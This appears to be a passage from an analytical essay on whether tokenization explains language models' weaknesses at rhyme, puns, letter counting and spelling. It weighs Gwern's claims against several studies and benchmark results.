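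These results contradict Gwern's claim that the encoding erases phonetic knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model had learned the sounds of common words from text, but it still didn't rhyme reliably. For 55 of 100 words that the researchers checked by hand, its ten most likely next tokens included a correct rhyme. For another 25, it failed even though the attention head was promoting the right sounds, so a lack of phonetic knowledge cannot explain those failures.

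Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measured how much tokenization limits models' knowledge of rhyme. They gave models 200 pairs of rhyming words and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, and trained a probe on the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart. Guessing would score 50%. In every rhyming pair the last three letters differed, as in "night" and "kite", so matching the endings didn't help. They then put slashes between the letters, which gave each letter its own token. They also tested ByT5, a model that reads raw bytes (roughly single characters in English) instead of tokens from a fixed list.

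| Model | Parameters | Best score, ordinary input | Best score, slashes between letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-small | 300 million | 80.1% | |

This is good evidence for a weaker version of Gwern's theory. ByT5-small matched models more than twenty times its size, and exposing the letters helped every model in the table. The slashes raised GPT-2's score by about 13 points but Llama's by only five and Mistral's by two, so the larger and newer models had recovered much of the loss without a change of encoding. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, as with Gwern's spaced letters, because both slashes and bytes make the input longer.

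The benefit did not carry over reliably to the models' answers. When Liao and Shi asked whether two words rhymed, slashes did not necessarily improve accuracy. Gwern likewise failed to get GPT-3 to rhyme by spacing out letters. To explain this, he has since compared a model that suddenly receives single letters to a person blind from birth who has just had eye surgery. A model may need to train on letters before it can use them well. If so, the decisive comparison is between models that differ only in their tokenizers, but ByT5 also differs from the others in design and training.

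Liao and Shi also compared where tokenizers split words with where the syllables break. "Musical" has three syllables, mu·si·cal, but a tokenizer may split it into mus·ical. The two differ at three of the six gaps between letters, which gives a distance of 0.5. Probes counted syllables much better in words with a distance of zero than in words above 0.25. This follows partly from how distance is defined, since a word with zero distance has as many tokens as syllables, and counting the tokens gives the answer. The zero-distance words had a smaller advantage when the task was to recover pronunciation.

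They kept the tokenizer and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 examples about rhyme, syllables and pronunciation. Each example's answer gave the words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, followed by reasoning based on those symbols. They also included 3,000 ordinary conversations, each with phonetic spellings for up to two words. The model improved on all three tasks, while its scores fell by about one percentage point on both a school mathematics test and a general knowledge test. Gwern had proposed something similar in 2020, converting random stretches of training text into phonetic symbols. The improvement supports his view that models lacked usable information about sound, and shows that a developer can supply some of that information without giving up BPE.

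### Puns and jokes

Gwern attributed bad puns to a model's inability to detect the play on sound. Without the sound, a pun is a sensible story that ends in an arbitrary word, and the model might learn that this is what humour is. Consistent with this, the quiz service Water Cooler Trivia found that wordplay and puns were GPT-3's two worst categories, though it did well on vocabulary.

Gwern later extended the tokenization explanation to ChatGPT's jokes. In a study he quotes, researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% were the same 25. ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but also made up explanations for jokes that made no sense. Gwern argued that a model that can't detect what makes a joke work would do best to repeat a few safe ones and to treat anything in the form of a joke as a joke.

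The repetition is poor evidence that tokenization hid the sounds of words from ChatGPT, however, because Gwern gives another sufficient explanation. Raters judge each answer separately, so training doesn't penalise a model for telling every user the same joke. Even a model with full access to the sounds of words could therefore end up repeating 25 jokes. The invented explanations are better evidence, although the accurate ones suggest that ChatGPT could connect at least the familiar jokes with their meanings.

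*Pun Unintended* (2025) tests the claim more directly. Its authors took puns and replaced the key word with a synonym, a word that sounds the same or a random word, so that the pun no longer worked. The models tended to call the altered sentences puns anyway, though they correctly rejected about 80% or more of ordinary sentences. This matches Gwern's description of a model that goes by the form of a joke. But the sound-alike words misled the models most, and random words misled them less. If sounds were entirely hidden, a sound-alike should have been no more tempting than any other wrong word. (Sound-alikes are often spelled alike too, and a sentence with one may still work as a pun when someone reads it aloud.)

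Weak knowledge of sound still causes errors, at least in small models. In *PunGraph* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to supply the second word that a pun plays on, and most of its mistakes were words that didn't sound similar enough. Audio input doesn't fully solve the problem, though. In *Words at Play* (2026), models that take in recorded speech usually did better than chance at telling whether a spoken sentence contained a pun, but they often failed to pick out the exact word.

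### The return of good verse

By January 2026, Gwern had changed his account of what held machine poetry back. In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, he describes his attempts since 2022 to get models to continue a poem by William Empson. GPT-3 could not rhyme reliably, which he still blames on BPE. ChatGPT could, but he then realised that it "could *only* rhyme" and that its verse had turned bland and sentimental. Good poetry came back in late 2024 and 2025. He credits this mainly to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and to developers' deliberate efforts to undo mode collapse, with continued scaling playing a smaller part.

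Gwern does not list a new tokenizer among the causes, but he does list reasoning models, partly because they can revise, which the early user had said GPT-3 could not do. His own method relied heavily on revision. In his prompt, he asked for ten ways to continue the poem, criticism of each, and at least two rounds of line-by-line editing, and he pooled the results from four models. His account is more about the quality of verse than the accuracy of rhymes, and he offers his ranking of the causes as a guess.

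His first prediction, that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, has held for GPT-3. The second has failed, because larger models do rhyme markedly better, and ChatGPT learned to rhyme at length without a change to its tokenizer, according to Leike. Both predictions rested on the claim that a model cannot learn to rhyme from BPE tokens. A one-billion-parameter Llama represents phonemes internally, which is enough to reject that claim. BPE does make the sounds of words harder to learn, especially for small models.

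## Letter counting, and what a claim of inability must rule out

In 2024, "How many r's are in strawberry?" became a popular example of a question that a child can answer and a language model can't. To answer it, a model has to recover the letters from the tokens, find the r's, and count them. Tokenization makes only the first step harder. If a model has the letters and still gets the wrong number, it failed to find the r's or to count them correctly.

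GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into st, raw and berry, but the word is a single token when a space comes before it. The model's input doesn't contain the individual letters in either case. To count the r's in the first case, the model must have learned that the three tokens contain zero, one and two r's, and it must add those numbers. In the second, it must have learned how the single token is spelled.

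### Which words models miscount

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on four kinds of questions about more than 10,000 words of four to ten letters. Positions are numbered from 0.

| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
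| Find a letter's last position | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry type of question was the easiest of the four. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers worked on it specifically after the publicity.

They then checked which properties of a word correlated with correct answers. When models counted occurrences of one letter, accuracy fell as the true count rose, with an average correlation of −0.31 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). The correlation with the number of tokens was only −0.05. On questions about a letter's position, however, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted GPT-4o's errors, with correlations of about −0.25. Token length also mattered across all seven models, but it was not the strongest factor. Finding a letter's position requires knowing the order of the letters inside a token, which is harder to get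 right when the token is long.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for counting in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* They asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models made mistakes in more than half. Errors correlated at 0.45 to 0.72 with the number of repeated letters, but at only 0.14 to 0.30 with the number of tokens. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that tokenization is not the fundamental problem.

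The correlations don't support that much, because nearly every word in both studies reached the models as tokens longer than one letter. The results show which hidden spellings are harder, not how the models would do if they could see the letters. Repeated letters could also cause errors either because a model counts badly or because of an encoding failure, in which the model has encoded that "berry" contains an r but not that it contains two.

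Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined whether small models represent letter counts internally. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words that contained a given letter one, two or three times. The models had to answer immediately, and most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen's base models nearly always answered 1. Yet probes trained on the activations at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words the model got wrong. In the last layers, the probability of the correct answer tended to fall.

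For these models, the fact that tokenization hides letters can't be the whole explanation, because information about the count survived the encoding but wasn't reflected in the answer. However, each probe handled only one letter, while the model had to work out which letter the question was about. Finding the information with a probe also doesn't show that the model could use it.

### Why adding separators gives conflicting results

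The obvious experiment is to put something between the letters and see whether the model counts better. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) did this in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, using random strings of a's and b's that no model could have memorized. They asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's and either give only the answer or write down a running count.

| Format | Answer only, 10–20 letters | Running count, 10–20 letters | Running count, 30–40 letters |
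|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1% | 45.7% | 2.0% |
| a b b a | 46.2% | 58.4% | 10.9% |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0% | 55.4% | 28.1% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 56.1% |

When the model miscounted the longest plain strings, it always counted too few a's, as one would expect if it missed some of those inside longer tokens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tokenization can severely limit a model's ability to count.

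Their own table suggests that something else changed too. With spaces between the letters, each token already contains just one letter and its space. Adding quotation marks still raised accuracy by a further 38 points, although spaces should have solved most of the problem if it were only hidden letters. Zhang and colleagues think a letter is easier to match when its token contains nothing else. The quotation marks also make the text longer and make the letters look like a list in a computer program, where items often need counting.

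The running count mattered as much as the format. Quotation marks alone raised accuracy on short strings from 30.1% to 50.7%. On the longest strings, GPT-4o mini got 7.9% right without a running count and 56.1% with one. The remaining errors come from losing track of the count, since the encoding did not hide any letters. The format mattered much less for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a running count, it scored 86.3% on short plain strings and 93.0% on short strings with quotation marks.

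Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing models on 500 English words. They separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas, but no separator helped every model. They also forced the tokenizer to treat each letter as its own token, without separators, and the models did about as well as before or worse. Xu and Ma considered the tokenization explanation refuted.

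The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xu and Ma's basic question did not ask for written reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues also saw smaller gains without it. When Xu and Ma asked for reasoning, GPT-4o answered all of their counting questions correctly. Splitting a word into single letters removes the tokenization obstacle, but a model that has to answer immediately still has to count the letters without writing out any steps.

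Separators are a poor way to isolate the effect of tokens. Uzan and Pinter object that separators make the input longer and unlike the text the model trained on, so they left the words they tested unaltered. The extra computation can help and the unfamiliar text can hurt, so these effects could cancel out and hide a real benefit from visible letters. A matched control would address this, such as the same number of dashes placed after the word instead of between its letters. Singh and Strouse used controls of this kind for right-to-left grouping.

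### How models learn to spell

A model has to learn the letters in its tokens from training text, which rarely mentions them. People have no reason to write that "strawberry" contains three r's, because any reader can see it.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied how this learning happens. They trained small models on 19 tasks with made-up words, 12 of which involved changing letters, for example by reversing a word or deleting every r. The models went for a long time without any success on the letter tasks and then improved suddenly. The improvement came later when the tokenizer had more tokens or when each token had more letters. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to

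√(V × k)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and k is the number of letters in each. A vocabulary four times as large therefore takes about twice as long to learn.

Cosma and colleagues also built a version that could look up each token's letters through an added network of one million parameters. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the ordinary 10-million-parameter model still had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 steps. With the added network, it began to succeed after 77,000. An ordinary model needed 150 million parameters to learn about as quickly. The tokenizer and the tasks stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that hiding letters from a model slows its learning, as Gwern argued. It also shows why larger models can overcome the problem. However, none of the tasks involved counting, and the models were tiny.

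Meta's Byte Latent Transformer offers a comparison at a more realistic scale. It reads raw bytes and groups them into patches of varying length instead of using a fixed list of tokens. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-editing tasks, it scored about twice as high as a Llama 3 model trained on the same data. It also has byte-handling components that Llama lacks, so the encoding was not quite the only difference. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *SUBTOKENTEST* that models without fixed tokens still struggle with character-level tasks.

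### Spelling it out

A model with an ordinary tokenizer can also access the letters in a word by writing them out. When it spells the word with spaces or dashes, it produces a separate token for each letter and can then work with those tokens. One user got GPT-3.5 to count the r's in "strawberry" correctly just by explicitly telling it to do this.

Reasoning models often break tokens into single characters without being told to. Hou and colleagues tested models on ten practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as solving ciphers, masking card numbers and reading game boards drawn in text. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 scored 0% at reconstructing text from a record of keystrokes, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored 94% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 30% and R1 81% at finding diagonal lines on a Gomoku board, where five stones in a row win. R1's written reasoning shows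 it breaking the board's tokens into single characters.

On the keystroke tasks, R1 used about a hundred times as many tokens as V3. Cutting the reasoning budget of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low reduced its score on the diagonals from 97% to 42%. But when Hou and colleagues forced a seven-billion-parameter model to reason for a set length on one task, its results peaked at around 2,000 tokens and got worse with longer reasoning. GPT-5 decoded or encoded only 40% of the cipher texts without an error.

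These results show that a model with a fixed list of tokens can do character-level tasks. They don't show how much of the earlier failure the encoding caused, because writing out the letters both reveals them to the model and lets it work step by step.

### The dispute over H-Test

Lee and Lim (2024) argued in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* that models trained only on text don't learn how language looks and sounds, which is a much broader claim than that models miscount letters. They compared such models to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and she seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

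Their benchmark, H-Test, has ten tasks. In each, a model sees up to 50 examples sorted into two groups and then must sort new ones without being told the rule. The two groups might differ in whether a sentence starts with a vowel, ends with a punctuation mark, contains a stray capital letter or repeats a word. Other tasks use palindromes or rhymes. The people who took the test got everything right.

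Six language-only models averaged about 45% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did no better than the 13-billion one. Giving the models more examples made little difference, and asking them to write out their reasoning usually lowered their scores. Lee and Lim also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task, without a significant improvement.

Gwern objected in an online discussion that the study couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of a lack of sensory experience, because none of the models tested read single characters. He also thought the researchers had dismissed scale too quickly. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu et al., 2022) reports that Google's PaLM models, which all used the same tokenizer, spelled more words correctly as they grew, rising from as low as 32% to 89%. An ability can also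 stay flat over several model sizes and then jump. As for the extra training, he argued that memorizing one pair of rhymes gives a model no information about another pair, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what its fine-tuning service did.

Lee and Lim answered that tokenization could not explain all ten tasks. They pointed to Repeated Word, where one group contains sentences like "Book wall fast fast jumps", and End Punctuation, where a model only has to notice where the punctuation is. Gwern replied that End Punctuation did sound like something tokenization would affect, and that scores on small artificial tests like Repeated Word are too noisy to show steady improvement with scale.

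Lee and Lim have the stronger argument here. A word that appears twice in a row normally gives the same token or tokens twice, so a model does not need to see the letters. Noise is also a weak explanation, because with 200 test cases per task, the standard error of a score at chance level is about 3.5 percentage points, too small to hide a real ability to solve the task. But Lee and Lim had also cited GPT-4's jump to 98% on Repeated Word as evidence that the largest gains came on tasks without a letter component. They later withdrew GPT-4's scores because they could not reproduce them a few weeks afterwards.

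The failure on Repeated Word still doesn't show that models lack sensory knowledge, because H-Test also requires a model to guess the rule. Lee and Lim deliberately didn't state the rule, because a model asked directly whether a sentence starts with a vowel could reason that "elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. So they accept that a model may have the relevant facts and still fail. In one punctuation example, a model looked for a difference in meaning rather than punctuation, and wrote about parks and umbrellas. Another participant in the discussion found that the embeddings of Mistral 7B clearly separate capitalized tokens from the rest, which suggests that at least some of the information was available.

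The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did much better, averaging 75.0% and 76.2%. Lee and Lim exclude both from their claim because they take in images as well as text. But when they compared an open 34-billion-parameter model with a version that could process images, the image-processing version scored only 55%, so vision alone does not produce the improvement. Lee and Lim say they can't explain it. Scale might explain it, but neither company has published the size of its model.

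### Finding the cause of a failure

Five kinds of test recur in these disputes, and each leaves something open.

| Test | Result that points to the encoding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the tokens | The letters or digits that matter share a token | The model may have learned them anyway |
| Reformat the input, with a control of the same length | Only the version that separates the letters helps | If nothing helps, the model may be unable to use single letters |
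| Ask the model to spell the word first | It misspells the word | If the answer improves, the written steps may be the reason |
| Compare errors with properties of the tokens | Errors rise with token length among otherwise similar words | The model never sees the letters of any of the words |
| Train models that differ only in their encoding | The model with visible letters does better | Small models may not behave like large ones |

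Inspecting the tokens takes seconds when the tokenizer is public, and would have shown that Repeated Word needs a different explanation from palindromes. Asking the model to spell the word is nearly as quick and helps locate the error. A model that writes s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y and then says it has 2 r's has recovered the letters and failed at a later step.

Such mistakes can also distort tests of more important abilities. Hou and colleagues give the example of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a map. When testers draw the map in text, one token may cover several squares. A model that misreads the map will make bad moves, and a tester could easily conclude that it can't plan. Hou and colleagues therefore kept the reasoning in their own tasks simple, so that failures would be more likely to come from misread characters.

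Gwern's maxim about sampling also applies to reformatting. If a model succeeds at a task once the text is reformatted, that disproves the claim that it can't do the task, but if it still fails, the cause is unclear. Its reasoning may be limited, or it may never have learned to work with single letters. Gwern's comparison with a person who gains sight late in life makes the second explanation seem plausible, and Xu and Ma's results partly support it. Their models could tell whether a film review was positive almost as well when given the text letter by letter, but counting did not get easier. So the models could use single letters to recognize words, but couldn't necessarily use them for everything else.

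As with rhyme, this makes the tokenization explanation hard to refute with prompts alone. A fairer test is to train one model on single characters and a similar model on tokens. If both make the same errors, tokenization is not the cause. This comparison also matters for claims that language models in general can't do something. Lee and Lim's title covers all language models, but they did not test one that reads characters.
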